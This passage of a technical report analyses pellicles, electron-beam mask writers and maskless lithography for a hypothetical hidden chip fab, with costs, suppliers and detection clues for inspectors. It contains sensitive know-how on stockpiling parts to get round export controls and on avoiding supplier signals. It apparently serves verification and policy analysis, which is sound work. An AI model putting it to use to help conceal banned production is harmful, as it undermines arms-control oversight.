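Until then, the state could use a stock of imported blanks. Three designs a year for four years would take 620 to 1,240 advanced blanks, which would cost at most about $12 million. A fab that kept one design, with two copies of each critical mask, would need only 70 to 140. Chinese mask shops can still buy those grades from Japan.

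## Does a fab need pellicles, and who makes them?

A hidden fab could stockpile blanks years in advance because it uses them only when it makes masks. Pellicles wear out as the fab prints, so it has to keep replacing them even if it never changes its design. Without pellicles, it would have to print from bare masks, as at least one leading chipmaker has done.

### Why dust on the film does not print

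An ordinary EUV scanner shrinks the mask's pattern four times in width, so a speck 1 micrometre wide on the pattern would print as a spot 250 nanometres wide, enough to cover several of a modern chip's finest wires. The Belgian research centre imec (2020) describes mounting the pellicle film a few millimetres above the pattern. The scanner's optics shrink depth by 4², or 16, times, so if the gap is 2 millimetres, the image of a speck on the film forms about 125 micrometres from the wafer's surface. The scanner keeps an image sharp over a depth of roughly λ / NA², or 13.5 / 0.33² = 124 nanometres, so the speck's image is about 1,000 times too far away to print.

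The speck still blocks a little light. The light that forms any one point of the image crosses the film in a circle about 0.33 millimetres wide (2 × 2 × 0.33 / 4). A speck 10 micrometres wide covers less than 0.1 per cent of that circle, which is harmless, but a flake 100 micrometres wide would cover 9 per cent and affect the chips.

DUV light crosses the pellicle only once, on its way from the mask to the lenses. The film is a fluorine-based polymer less than a micrometre thick. Manufacturers choose a thickness at which reflections from its two faces cancel, which is any multiple of λ / 2n. For a wavelength λ of 193 nanometres and a refractive index n of about 1.4, that is every 69 nanometres. The film typically passes about 99 per cent of the light.

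### Films that survive EUV light

EUV light crosses the film on the way to the mirror mask and again on the way back. A film that passes 90 per cent of the light each time lets through 81 per cent overall (0.9 × 0.9), so the scanner has to expose each wafer for 23 per cent longer (1 ÷ 0.81) to deliver the same dose. According to AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes*, ASML's polysilicon film was 50 nanometres thick and passed 78 per cent in 2016, which leaves 61 per cent after two crossings.

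The film heats up as it absorbs light. Purwar and Kim (2023) put the load from a 600-watt light source at more than 30 watts per square centimetre, about 300 times the intensity of direct sunlight. The film hangs in a near-vacuum and loses most of its heat by radiation, which grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Raising the source from 400 to 1,000 watts would therefore raise the film's absolute temperature by about 26 per cent (2.5^¼ ≈ 1.26), for example from 700°C to about 950°C.

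Hydrogen also damages the film. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) explains that EUV scanners contain hydrogen at about 5 pascals, a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, to keep the mirrors clean. EUV light turns this gas into a reactive plasma, which etches carbon nanotubes even though they tolerate heat well. The Japanese adhesive-tape company Lintec found that this etching is fastest at 300 to 400°C and negligible above 900°C, according to TrendForce's *Japan's Adhesive Tape Firm Lintec Targets EUV Pellicles* (2026). Lintec has reinforced the outer part of its film, presumably because the edges run cooler than the middle.

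The table compares reported results with goals that companies have not yet shown they can reach.

| Film | Light passed in one crossing | Light left at the end | Source power | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer, for DUV | about 99% | 99% | not a limit | until the mask's next clean |
| ASML polysilicon, 2016 | 78% | 61% | 175 W, simulated | not given |
| ASML, 2021 | 90.6% | 82% | 400 W | not given |
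| S&S Tech metal silicide | 92%, then 90% after 4 hours | 85%, then 81% | 400 W | broke after 5 hours |
| S&S Tech coated nanotubes | not given | not given | not given | 13 hours |
| Multi-layer film, Hong and colleagues | over 90% | over 81% | over 400 W | 10,000 wafers |
| Mitsui nanotubes, planned product | at least 92% | at least 85% | over 1,000 W | not given |
| Mitsui, development goal | at least 95% | at least 90% | 1,000 W | 10,000 wafers |

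*ASML to supply EUV pellicle with over 90% transmittance* (Lee, 2021) gives the figures for ASML's 2021 film, and Chen reports the figures for S&S Tech's. Chen's numbers imply 1,400 wafers a day, so 5 hours of printing is about 300 wafers and 13 hours is about 760. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported a full-size film that could process 10,000 wafers, more than 30 times as many as S&S Tech's silicide film. Test conditions may explain part of the gap, since continuous laboratory exposure can be harsher than ordinary printing.

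The goal for future films is also uncertain. Mitsui Chemicals (2026) gives it as 10,000 wafers at 1,000 watts, while Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry gives 20,000 for the same subsidised project. The ministry expects scanners of that power after 2030. If commercial films already lasted well beyond 10,000 wafers, the lower goal would be modest even at the higher power.

### Who makes EUV pellicles

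ASML was the only supplier until it licensed its design to Mitsui Chemicals, a Japanese company that has sold pellicles since 1984. Mitsui began commercial production at its Iwakuni-Ohtake plant in May 2021 (Mitsui Chemicals, 2021).

Mitsui is developing its next product, a nanotube film, with imec. Nanotube films that imec put into a working scanner in 2020 passed up to 97 per cent of the EUV light. Nanotube films also pass the DUV light that some inspection machines use, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Imec and Mitsui Partner on Key EUV Lithography Component*, so a fab could check a mask without taking the film off. Mitsui Chemicals (2023) specified at least 94 per cent transmission when it announced the partnership. Five months later, Mitsui Chemicals (2024) announced a production line for 5,000 sheets a year and specified 92 per cent or more. A nanotube film has to be dense enough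 to last, so Mitsui may have accepted lower transmission to make the film more durable.

That line is late, and its opening is unconfirmed. It was originally due for completion in December 2025, and Mitsui Chemicals (2025) still gave that date in August 2025. A year later, Mitsui Chemicals' *2026年度第1四半期決算の概要及び2026年度上期業績予想の概要* (2026) moved completion to October 2026 and listed start-up costs for the film. Mitsui Chemicals' *IR News* (2026) contains no notice of an opening up to 17 November, although the company might not announce openings on its investor pages.

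Lintec plans to invest about 7 billion yen ($44 million) to make about 10,000 nanotube sheets a year, twice Mitsui's planned output, starting as early as 2026. Nenni puts the price of an EUV pellicle near $30,000 in *TSMC Repurposing Old Fabs to Bring EUV Pellicle Production In-House*, a SemiWiki post. At that price, Lintec's yearly output would sell for $300 million, more than six times the investment. Lintec probably expects prices to fall steeply, or does not expect to reach full output soon.

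In South Korea, S&S Tech and FST are developing pellicle films. FST is almost certainly Fine Semitech, a Korean pellicle company, though AnandTech identifies it as Freudenberg Sealing Technologies, a German seal maker with the same initials.

TSMC makes its own EUV pellicles. In 2024 it claimed that they lasted four times as long as commercial ones, processed 4.5 times as many wafers and had one-eightieth of the defects (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). It gave no absolute figures, so outsiders can't check how good either product is. In September 2025 the trade newspaper Digitimes reported that TSMC was converting old factories to make more pellicles (Chen and Li, *TSMC turns legacy fabs into EUV pellicle powerhouse*). Nenni identifies one of the factories as Fab 3 in Hsinchu and says it was converted in 2024. His post and other accounts from September 2025 are probably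 based on the Digitimes report, so they add little confirmation.

These newcomers suggest that the pellicle market is easier to enter than the market for EUV blanks. But a state that wanted its own film would need somewhere to test it, because a film that breaks inside a scanner scatters fragments over the mask and stops production. A laboratory test needs both strong EUV light and hydrogen plasma. Mitsui's subsidised project includes buying an EUV exposure machine to test films. A state that already had EUV scanners could instead give up some of their production time for testing.

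### Printing EUV layers without a film

TSMC began making chips with EUV in 2019. According to Bits&Chips' *Imec develops carbon nanotube EUV pellicle*, TSMC disclosed in a company blog post that it left the pellicle off its EUV masks because the film wasted light. Nenni also says that TSMC used none at 7 nanometres, but thinks that a fab has to use them today. That would fit with Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Pellicles Finally Ready*, which reported in 2021 that pellicles were becoming a requirement for critical chips.

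Evidence about other chipmakers is weaker. A commenter on Nenni's post writes that Samsung only recently announced that it would use EUV pellicles, which would mean that its earlier EUV chips were made with bare masks. The commenter also says that Intel has used them for years, despite long internal arguments about whether the protection was worth the machine time lost to broken films. A Chinese news report from 环球网, *台积电整合 8 英寸旧厂,自研 EUV 薄膜推动降本增效*, claims that most fabs could only print without a pellicle. But it also describes earlier EUV pellicles as mostly organic, which is true of DUV ones, so its account of industry practice deserves little weight.

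TSMC has sold EUV chips made without pellicles, but that does not show that a fab could do the same with AI chips. Shilov says that TSMC's first EUV process served Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, whose phone processors are small enough for several to fit in one exposure. A large AI die fills most of the exposure, so a particle on the mask can damage every chip on the wafer, as a buried defect in a blank would.

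The particle is also harder to find if the mask holds only one die. Wafer inspection, like mask inspection, usually compares copies of the same chip. With such a mask, every chip on the wafer has the same flaw, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The fab has to compare them with the design file or with a wafer it printed when the mask was clean.

The share of dies lost depends on how often particles land on the masks. Chen reports that ASML aimed for no more than one new particle per 10,000 wafers on a mask without a pellicle. The hidden fab in the earlier example prints 10,000 wafers a month with 11 EUV masks, so at that rate it would get about 11 particles a month across the set. The fab would inspect printed wafers at fixed intervals and clean the mask when it found a flaw, but any wafers printed since the particle landed would be defective. The table shows the share of dies lost if every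 particle ruins the die it lands on and the fab cannot save any wafer.

| New particles per mask | Wafers between inspections | Inspections a day | Dies lost, one per exposure | Dies lost, ten per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 wafers | 500 | 7 | 24% | 2.7% |
| 1 per 10,000 wafers | 100 | 36 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 per 1,000 wafers | 100 | 36 | 42% | 5% |
| 1 per 100,000 wafers | 500 | 7 | 2.7% | 0.3% |

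These losses are upper limits. Some particles land where they do no harm, and an AI chip can still work with a damaged core switched off. The fab could also hold each batch until the inspection finished, then strip the resist from any bad wafers and print them again, which would slow production but save the chips.

Cleanliness matters more than how often the fab inspects its masks. TSMC says it cut particle contamination on its masks by 90 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and a hidden fab with less experience would probably do worse than TSMC did in 2019. If contamination ran at ten times ASML's target rate, a fab printing large dies without pellicles would lose much of its output.

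Bare masks also need more cleaning. If a particle landed on a mask every 10,000 wafers, the mask would need 12 cleans a year, more than the 10 that Chen assumes an EUV mask can withstand. A fab that kept one design for five years would need about 90 EUV blanks instead of 45.

Pellicles would cost much less than those losses if they lasted long enough. The fab passes wafers under EUV masks 1.32 million times a year (10,000 × 12 × 11). If each film lasted 10,000 wafers, the fab would need 132 a year, at a cost of about $4 million. S&S Tech's silicide film lasted about 300 wafers, so the fab would need 4,400 a year, at a cost of $132 million, and might reasonably prefer bare masks.

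### Pellicles for a fab without EUV

A fab that prints with DUV immersion needs only polymer pellicles, which Nenni prices at about $600. Mitsui, Shin-Etsu and a few smaller companies make them. Japan's industry became more concentrated when Mitsui bought the pellicle business of another chemical company, Asahi Kasei. That business had been gaining market share in immersion pellicles, according to Kemicalinfo's *Mitsui Chemicals to Acquire Pellicle Business of Asahi Kasei*. Mitsui set up a new subsidiary in July 2023 that makes them at a plant in Nobeoka (Mitsui Chemicals, 2023).

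A hidden DUV fab would stand to lose more dies without pellicles than an EUV fab, because it prints more fine layers. If particles landed on its 24 to 48 critical masks at ASML's target rate for EUV, and the fab inspected every hundredth wafer, it could lose 11 to 21 per cent of its large dies. Particle rates may differ in DUV scanners, which work in clean air instead of a near-vacuum.

But the fab could easily stock enough pellicles. A mask kept in very dry air can print about 50,000 wafers before it needs cleaning and a new pellicle. A set of 85 masks, each printing 120,000 wafers a year, would use 204 pellicles a year. They would cost about $122,000, and a five-year supply about $610,000. The glue on the frames might limit how long the fab could store pellicles, so it might have to stock film and frames separately and assemble them as needed.

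Public evidence about Chinese makers of immersion-grade pellicles is scarce, so how well a Chinese fab could replace Japanese pellicles today is unclear. Making a pellicle is much simpler than making a blank. The manufacturer spins a polymer solution onto a smooth plate, lets it dry, peels off the film and glues it to a frame. A year's supply of films would weigh about 5 grams if each were 0.8 micrometres thick and roughly 110 by 144 millimetres, the size of the film that Hong and colleagues made.

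The hard part of making a pellicle is finding a polymer that stays clear under 193-nanometre light, and China has a large fluorochemical industry that could work on the problem. A domestic film that lasted half as long as Mitsui's would double the number of mask cleans to 24 in five years, so the fab would need three copies of each mask instead of two. A film that lasted a tenth as long would require a clean every 5,000 wafers, and masks would wear out in about five months. The state would therefore need a reasonably good film, but not one as good as Mitsui's.

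### A weak chokepoint

Pellicles are close to necessary for a fab without EUV, but they are so cheap and easy to stockpile that cutting off the supply would not stop production. EUV pellicles are harder to replace and come from fewer companies, but a fab can do without them if it accepts lower output and more inspection. An embargo would hurt a hidden EUV fab most if the fab made large dies and had little experience keeping masks clean.

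EUV pellicles could still give inspectors a clue that blanks cannot. A fab uses them in proportion to the wafers it prints, so regular orders would indicate how much it was producing, even if it had stopped designing new chips. The hidden fab's 132 a year would be 0.9 per cent of the 15,000 sheets that Mitsui and Lintec together plan to make. But a state could buy five years' supply, or 660 sheets, for about $20 million before an agreement began, and a chipmaker that made its own pellicles, as TSMC does, would place no orders.

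## Who owns the machines that write advanced masks?

A state can store blanks and pellicles for years, but it needs a mask writer to turn the blanks into masks. Writers are large, expensive machines that mask shops use for many years, so their makers know who bought them and usually keep servicing them. Three companies make almost all the electron-beam writers for advanced masks: IMS Nanofabrication in Austria, and NuFlare Technology and JEOL in Japan. A hidden fab is more likely to have to deal with them if it needs a multi-beam writer, because older shaped-beam machines are much more common.

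### One shot at a time

A variable-shaped-beam writer sends its electron beam through two openings, one after the other. Where the openings overlap, they form a small rectangle or triangle. The machine flashes that shape onto the resist, steers the beam to the next position and flashes again. The time it needs for one mask is

time = shots × (dose ÷ current density + settling time)

The dose is the electric charge each square centimetre of resist needs. The current density is how quickly the beam delivers that charge. The settling time is the pause between shots while the steering electronics stabilise.

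NuFlare's EBM-8000, which the company planned to ship from late 2011, reached a current density of 400 amperes per square centimetre, twice that of the previous model, according to Sangyo Times. At that density, a resist that needs 50 microcoulombs per square centimetre takes 0.125 microseconds (50 ÷ 400) to expose in each shot. If settling adds 0.1 microseconds, each shot takes 0.225 microseconds, compared with 0.35 on the older model. On these assumptions, doubling the current density cut the time per shot by only 36 per cent, and a brighter electron source also wears out sooner.

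| Shots per mask | Dose of 50 µC/cm² | Dose of 150 µC/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6 hours | 13 hours |
| 500 billion | 31 hours | 66 hours |
| 1 trillion | 63 hours | 132 hours |

Masks for newer chips need more shots and a higher dose. The extra shots come from optical proximity correction and from curved edges, which the machine builds from many tiny rectangles. The higher dose reduces the random variation in how many electrons land on each spot. A square 20 nanometres wide receives about 1,250 electrons at the lower dose, and that number varies by about 2.8 per cent from one square to the next (1 ÷ √1,250). Tripling the dose cuts the variation to 1.6 per cent, which makes edges smoother and line widths more even.

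### A quarter of a million beams

A multi-beam writer spreads electrons from one source into a wide beam and passes it through a plate with about 262,000 holes, which splits it into small beams. Below the plate, a chip with tiny electrodes at each hole can deflect that hole's beam into a stop plate, away from the mask. Lenses shrink the array of beams 200 times, and the machine sweeps it across the blank, switching each beam on or off at every position.

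Since the pattern makes no difference to the writing time, the shortest possible time is roughly

time = dose × area ÷ total current

NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS, released in 2022, has a total beam current of 2.1 microamperes. Writing an area of 104 by 130 millimetres (135 square centimetres) at a dose of 150 microcoulombs per square centimetre needs about 0.02 coulombs, which would take 2.7 hours at full current. NuFlare specifies 8.7 hours, more than three times as long. The beams are not all on the whole time, since the machine has to load pattern data, turn the stage round at the end of each strip and leave room for extra dose where the pattern is sparse. The specified time is almost the same at 130 microcoulombs per square centimetre (8.6 hours), which suggests that loading data limits the speed more than the current does.

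Reported gains in mask shops are of the same order. A multi-beam writer at Tekscend Photomask in Dresden cut the time for complex masks from several days to 7–12 hours, according to Semiconductor Digest. IMS specifies 3–5 hours for the same model, the MBMW-100 Flex, on masks for 32- to 10-nanometre chips, so the longer figure probably refers to harder masks or slower resists. In *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*, Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026) claim that IMS's newest machine, with 590,000 beams, writes EUV masks for 2-nanometre chips more than ten times as fast as a shaped-beam writer. All three work for IMS, but their claim is consistent with the table, where a trillion shots at the higher dose take 132 hours.

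Shaped-beam writers can still be faster for simple patterns. A mask with 100 billion shots and a sensitive resist takes 6 hours on a shaped-beam writer, compared with 8.7 hours on the multi-beam writer, so a shop has good reason to keep both.

### Which kind a hidden fab needs

A fab with EUV would want a multi-beam writer. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, said when announcing a 2022 industry survey that in practice multi-beam machines were writing all production EUV masks (eBeam Initiative (2022)).

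A fab that prints with DUV immersion can do without a multi-beam mask writer. Mask shops relied mainly on shaped-beam writers down to roughly the 5-nanometre generation, and multi-beam machines were "just emerging" when Semiconductor Engineering published *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*. Better software has also narrowed the gap between the two. In a joint study with the memory maker Micron, engineers chose the shaped-beam writer's shots by simulating the mask and the printed wafer together, instead of just cutting the number of shots. Semiconductor Engineering's *Will variable-shape e-beam (VSB) photomask writers ever be used to write curvilinear* reports that the resulting masks performed about as well on the wafer as curved patterns from a multi-beam writer, with only slightly more shots than Micron's ordinary masks. The method does not suit EUV masks.

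A mask writer that takes 10 hours per mask and runs 80 per cent of the time can write about 700 masks a year (8,760 hours × 0.8 ÷ 10). In the base case, the hidden fab needs 550 blanks a year, which would take up 78 per cent of that capacity even if the fab wrote its coarse layers on the same machine.

A shaped-beam writer would be slower, so the fab would use it only for the critical layers and write the rest with a laser writer. At an average of 30 hours per mask, the shaped-beam writer could write about 234 critical masks a year. The table uses the earlier upper estimate of 48 critical masks in a set of 85, and counts rejected plates because most of them also use writing time.

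| Hidden fab | Blanks a year | Multi-beam writers, all layers | Shaped-beam writers, critical layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design kept for five years | 48 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Base case, three designs a year | 550 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Base case, inexperienced mask shop | 1,275 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Many test chips, denser process | 4,600 | 6.6 | 11 |

If only 24 layers were critical, the numbers in the last column would halve, and one shaped-beam writer would be enough for the base case. Developing a process would still take several machines.

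Mask-writing speed would rarely delay the fab once it had a working process. One multi-beam writer could finish a set of 85 masks in about 44 days, or one mask every 12 to 13 hours. A fab usually takes about a day to process each mask layer, so the writer could stay ahead of the first wafers. Breakdowns are a greater danger for a fab with only one writer, because they stop all new designs.

### Three makers and their owners

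| Maker | Country | Owner | Main mask writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Nanofabrication | Austria | Intel about 70%, Bain Capital about 20%, TSMC about 10% | Multi-beam |
| NuFlare Technology | Japan | Toshiba | Shaped-beam and multi-beam |
| JEOL | Japan | Public shareholders | Shaped-beam, and the platform for IMS's machines |
| Mycronic | Sweden | Public shareholders | Laser, for coarse layers |

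IMS installed the first test version of its multi-beam mask writer, now the leading one, in 2013 and began selling the production version in 2016. According to IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL partner to provide world's 1st production Multi-Beam Mask Writer* (2017), IMS makes the electron optics and JEOL makes the platform, including a stage that floats on air bearings inside the vacuum. IMS is an Austrian company with an American majority owner, and JEOL is Japanese, so the Austrian, American or Japanese government could probably stop a sale.

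In September 2023, Intel agreed to sell about 10 per cent of IMS to TSMC, three months after agreeing to sell about 20 per cent to the investment firm Bain Capital (Intel, 2023). Both deals valued IMS at about $4.3 billion. Intel kept the majority and runs IMS as a separate company. No later change of ownership is known, but the shares in the table may be out of date. Intel and TSMC, two of IMS's largest customers, now own most of it, and both have a strong interest in a reliable supply of its machines.

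NuFlare began as the chip-equipment division of Toshiba Machine and became a separate company in August 2002, according to a company history in SEAJ Journal (2015), the magazine of Japan's chip-equipment association. Toshiba bought out the other shareholders in 2020. NuFlare released its MBM-2000 multi-beam writer in 2021 and a faster model, the MBM-3000, in 2023. Its latest model, the MBM-4000, is meant for the 1.4-nanometre generation and won an industry award in June 2026, according to Washinmura's *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026).

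The only public figure for the two companies' market shares comes from a weak source. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Growth 2024-2030*, an advertisement for a market-research report, gives IMS more than 75 per cent of multi-beam sales.

JEOL's position is different because much of its business is in older, single-beam mask writers. In its annual securities report of June 2026, JEOL described orders and sales of these machines as steady, but said multi-beam machines were recovering more slowly than expected because major customers had delayed their investment. Revenue in its industrial machinery division, which includes both types, fell 14.8 per cent to 48.1 billion yen (about $320 million).

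### How many machines there are

No public source gives the number of mask writers by country or type. The manufacturers do not publish their customer lists, and mask shops announce purchases only when they choose to. The number can be estimated from the masks the machines produce.

Many of the 180,000 masks that shaped-beam writers made in the 2019 survey were for older chips and quick to write. If the average mask took 5 hours, a machine running 80 per cent of the time could write 1,400 a year, and about 130 machines could have written them all. At 10 hours, it would have taken about 260. The real number worldwide was probably higher, because no shop keeps every machine busy and the survey covered only 11 companies.

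NuFlare's annual report for the year to March 2019 shows sales of 57.8 billion yen, including inspection machines, other equipment and servicing. If half came from new mask writers at 3 billion yen each, NuFlare sold about 10 that year. Ten years at that rate would add about 100 machines to those mask shops already had, which is roughly consistent with a world total somewhere in the hundreds. The price is a guess, and halving it would double the estimated number of machines sold.

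There are far fewer multi-beam writers. If the world uses about 22,000 EUV blanks a year, as Samsung's purchases suggested, and each machine writes 700 masks a year, then at least 31 machines are needed. Shops also use multi-beam writers for difficult DUV masks, so the total could easily be twice that.

Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC among the chipmakers that depend on fast mask writing. The list is not complete, but it includes no Chinese company. Tekscend Photomask (2024) announced that November that the machine in Dresden was the first multi-beam writer in Europe, eight years after IMS began selling them. Purchases seem likely to grow. In the 2025 survey described in Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*, 88 per cent of respondents expected sales of multi-beam writers to rise over the next three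 years. Respondents also ranked mask writing first among the areas that needed investment at the leading edge in 2026.

The makers could probably draw up a complete list of multi-beam machines in a day, since there are only a few dozen and their owners are well known. A list of shaped-beam machines would be longer and less reliable, because some are more than twenty years old and may have changed hands.

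### Shaped-beam machines already in China

China has shaped-beam writers and is still buying them. Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, which covers results to December 2024, describes demand for single-beam mask writers as strong, "especially in China". JEOL's 2026 report lists a Shanghai subsidiary that only maintains industrial machinery, which JEOL probably wouldn't keep unless it had a fair number of machines to look after.

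The number of machines can only be guessed. If shaped-beam writers made 30 per cent of Guanshi Technology's planned 12,450 masks a year, as in the 2019 survey, and spent 5 hours on each, its factory would need about three machines. Fifteen independent mask shops of that size would have about 40 in total, and chipmakers' own shops would have more. Some of the fifteen are probably smaller or have only laser writers, so the figure for the independent shops may be lower.

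The base-case hidden fab would need 155 to 310 critical masks a year, which would take 4,650 to 9,300 hours to write. Forty machines running 80 per cent of the time provide about 280,000 hours a year, so the fab would use 2 to 3 per cent of that time. If only a quarter of the machines were accurate enough, the share would be 7 to 13 per cent.

Accuracy matters most for multi-patterned layers. The MBM-2000PLUS places shapes within 1.3 nanometres of their intended position across the mask. If an older writer is accurate only to 5 nanometres, the scanner shrinks that error to 1.25 nanometres on the wafer, and the errors of two independent masks combine to 1.25 × √2, or about 1.8 nanometres. A 7-nanometre-class process can tolerate perhaps 3 nanometres of misalignment from all causes, so mask errors would use up much of that allowance. The shop can reduce this error by writing both masks on the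 same machine, because any error that repeats on both masks cancels out.

SMIC's chips are the best evidence that Chinese mask-writing machines are good enough, because the chips' multi-patterned layers needed masks that some machine had to write. A foreign mask shop could have supplied some of them, but relying on one would have been a large risk for SMIC while the United States was tightening its restrictions. A hidden fab that copied SMIC's process could probably use the same machines.

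### Running a writer without its maker

Vendors' engineers install a mask writer, align its optics and return for regular maintenance. Moving a machine to a hidden site would mean repeating much of the installation. The new room would need a floor almost free of vibration, shielding against stray magnetic fields and a very steady temperature. The mask shop's own staff calibrate the machine daily. They write a test plate, measure where the shapes landed and enter corrections, so they need an accurate measuring machine too.

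A multi-beam writer depends more on its maker for parts. In NuFlare's design, the electrons have their full energy of 50,000 electronvolts when they reach the chip that switches the beams, and the X-rays they produce there can damage its circuits. NuFlare has reported about a year of stable running. IMS sends the electrons through at a tenth of that energy and accelerates them afterwards. Its switching chips last more than 2.5 years on average, and some have lasted more than 5.5 years. NuFlare's electron source also lasts about a year. Five years of operation would use about five sources and between two and five switching chips. A state could buy these in advance, but ordering five years' parts at once would look odd to the seller.

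The older machines, shaped-beam writers, are easier to keep running because they have no switching chip and their electron source is typically a small crystal of lanthanum hexaboride, which electron microscopes also use. Software is less of an obstacle, since a machine can keep running the version it has. But the correction settings depend on the resist, so a shop that changed resists would have to work out new settings without the maker's help.

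How long a mask writer runs without outside support is not public. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsupported machine runs for two years on average before a fault its owner cannot repair, and that these faults occur at random. Suppose also that the state runs one machine at a time and keeps the others switched off as spares.

| Machines the state has | Chance that one still works after five years |
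|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |

The chances would be better if engineers took working parts from the broken machines. Old mask writers could supply both whole machines and parts. Tekscend Photomask (2025) installed a Mycronic laser writer in France partly to replace equipment at the end of its life, and other shops that replace their old machines have to sell or scrap them.

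A fab that kept making one chip design might not need its mask writer for long. A multi-beam writer could write all 240 blanks for the fab's five-year supply of masks in 125 days. A shaped-beam writer would take 110 to 220 days to write the 70 to 140 blanks for the critical layers. After that, a breakdown would matter little unless an accident destroyed both copies of a mask.

Manufacturers learn the most about a mask writer during service visits, when their engineers see where it is, how many hours it has run and which parts have worn out. Regular orders for electron sources would also indicate how heavily the machine was used. No public source describes what information mask writers send back to their manufacturers between visits, and many mask shops would object to any connection that might leak their customers' designs. Even a manufacturer with full access to the running hours would have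 difficulty spotting hidden work in a declared shop, because 300 extra masks a year would look like an ordinary rise in business. A machine that disappears from the service records is a better clue, though the owner can claim to have scrapped it.

### Mask writers made in China

As of late 2026, no Chinese company is publicly known to sell an electron-beam mask writer for production. China's best-known electron-beam machine is Xizhi, which the city of Hangzhou presented in August 2025 as the country's first homegrown one. eHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) reports that it is for quantum chips and research into new semiconductors. Export controls had kept leading Chinese institutions, including the University of Science and Technology of China, from buying similar machines abroad. TrendForce reports a precision of 0.6 nanometres and a line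 width of 8 nanometres.

Xizhi draws directly on silicon wafers, without a mask, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Writing a mask is in some ways easier for a machine of this kind, since the pattern is four times larger than on the wafer and has to be drawn only once. The first difficulty is speed. A Chinese patent on focusing several electron beams puts the scanning speed of single-beam machines at 50 to 100 million spots a second, with little room for improvement, as quoted by tokenanalyst in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a post on a defence forum. With 16-nanometre spots and a pattern covering 30 per cent of the 135-square-centimetre area, one mask has about 16 trillion spots and would take 1.8 to 3.7 days at those speeds. A single set of 24 to 48 critical masks would take 44 to 176 days, not counting rejects.

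A commercial shop could not work at that speed, but a hidden fab that kept to one design could. Keeping the pattern in place for days is the harder problem. Silica expands as it warms, so a drift of 0.02 degrees during writing would shift the far side of the pattern by a nanometre. Xizhi's precision was published without the area over which it applies, so it can't be compared with the 1.3 nanometres that NuFlare achieves across a whole mask.

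The forum poster reads the patent as a design for a Chinese multi-beam mask writer. The patent's number ends in U, which marks a utility model, a type of Chinese patent that examiners do not check in depth for originality. The patent is evidence that somebody in China is working on the idea, but not that a machine exists.

Chinese laser writers are further along. A draft prospectus filed in Hong Kong in March 2026 by a Chinese maker of circuit-board imaging machines describes the company as one of three in China with products for making masks. According to its industry overview, the finest lines that machines of this general type produce in volume are about 100 nanometres wide. Both claims come from a consultancy hired by the company. If they are roughly right, Chinese laser writers could draw many of the 37 to 61 coarse masks in the hidden fab's set, leaving only the critical ones for an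 electron beam.

Five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for how long China would take to build a production electron-beam writer that could handle 7-nanometre-class masks, though this is hard to judge from outside. A multi-beam writer would probably take longer because it also needs the switching chip. Toshiba's laboratory began its research on electron-beam writers in the 1970s, and the shaped-beam method came out of a Japanese government project with five electronics companies between 1976 and 1980. The first machines were for much coarser chips, and decades of improvement followed. Even with that experience, NuFlare released the MBM-2000 five years after IMS started selling its production machine. A Chinese programme could go straight to a modern shaped-beam design, study the machines already in China's mask shops and hire people who have run them.

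## Can chips be printed without ordinary masks?

A state that could not get blanks or mask writers might try to print chips without masks. Electron beams can draw a pattern straight onto the wafer, as Hangzhou's Xizhi machine does. Japan's Canon sells a machine that stamps the pattern into the resist, and an American start-up is developing a way to print with X-rays. The state could also make ordinary masks from old plates.

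### Drawing on wafers with electrons

The time needed for direct writing is the dose times the area, divided by the beam current, as in multi-beam mask writing. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre takes about 21,200 microcoulombs. A current of 1 microampere delivers 1 microcoulomb a second, so one fully exposed layer takes 21,200 seconds, or 5.9 hours. If the beam exposes only 30 per cent of the wafer, the layer still takes 1.8 hours. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* gives more than 6,000 wafers a day for the latest immersion scanners. A rate of 6,000 a day is 250 an hour, nearly 1,500 times as fast as direct writing of a fully exposed layer.

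Writing an advanced mask with an electron beam takes about 20,000 microcoulombs of charge, nearly as much as writing one layer directly on one wafer, but the mask can then print tens of thousands of wafers. A fab that has both an electron-beam machine and blanks is therefore better off making masks, unless it wants only a few wafers.

Finer patterns take longer still, because a shape half as wide needs four times the dose to keep the random variation in electrons the same. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) attributes to Tennant a similar general rule, that speed falls as a power of resolution. It reports that a heated tip draws 10-nanometre features at 10,000 to 100,000 square micrometres an hour. At the higher speed, one wafer layer would take about 80 years.

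Raising the current in a single electron beam blurs the pattern, because electrons repel each other, so the Dutch company Mapper Lithography spread the current over many beams. *MAPPER progress towards a High Volume Manufacturing EBDW system*, by de Boer, Dansberg and colleagues, describes a design with 13,260 beams, each split into 49 smaller ones. Together they would deliver 170 microamperes, enough to expose a whole wafer at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre in about two minutes. Mapper was aiming for 10 wafers an hour.

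At that current, supplying the pattern data becomes a bottleneck. A scanner avoids this because the mask holds the whole pattern. The 13,260 beams each need 3.5 gigabits a second, for a total of 46 terabits a second. The machine must also reprocess 8 terabytes in 4 seconds to correct the pattern for small errors in beam position. Mapper planned to use 1,560 programmable chips for this. *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) proposes compressing the pattern and unpacking it inside the beam array.

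### Mapper's failure and Multibeam's new machine

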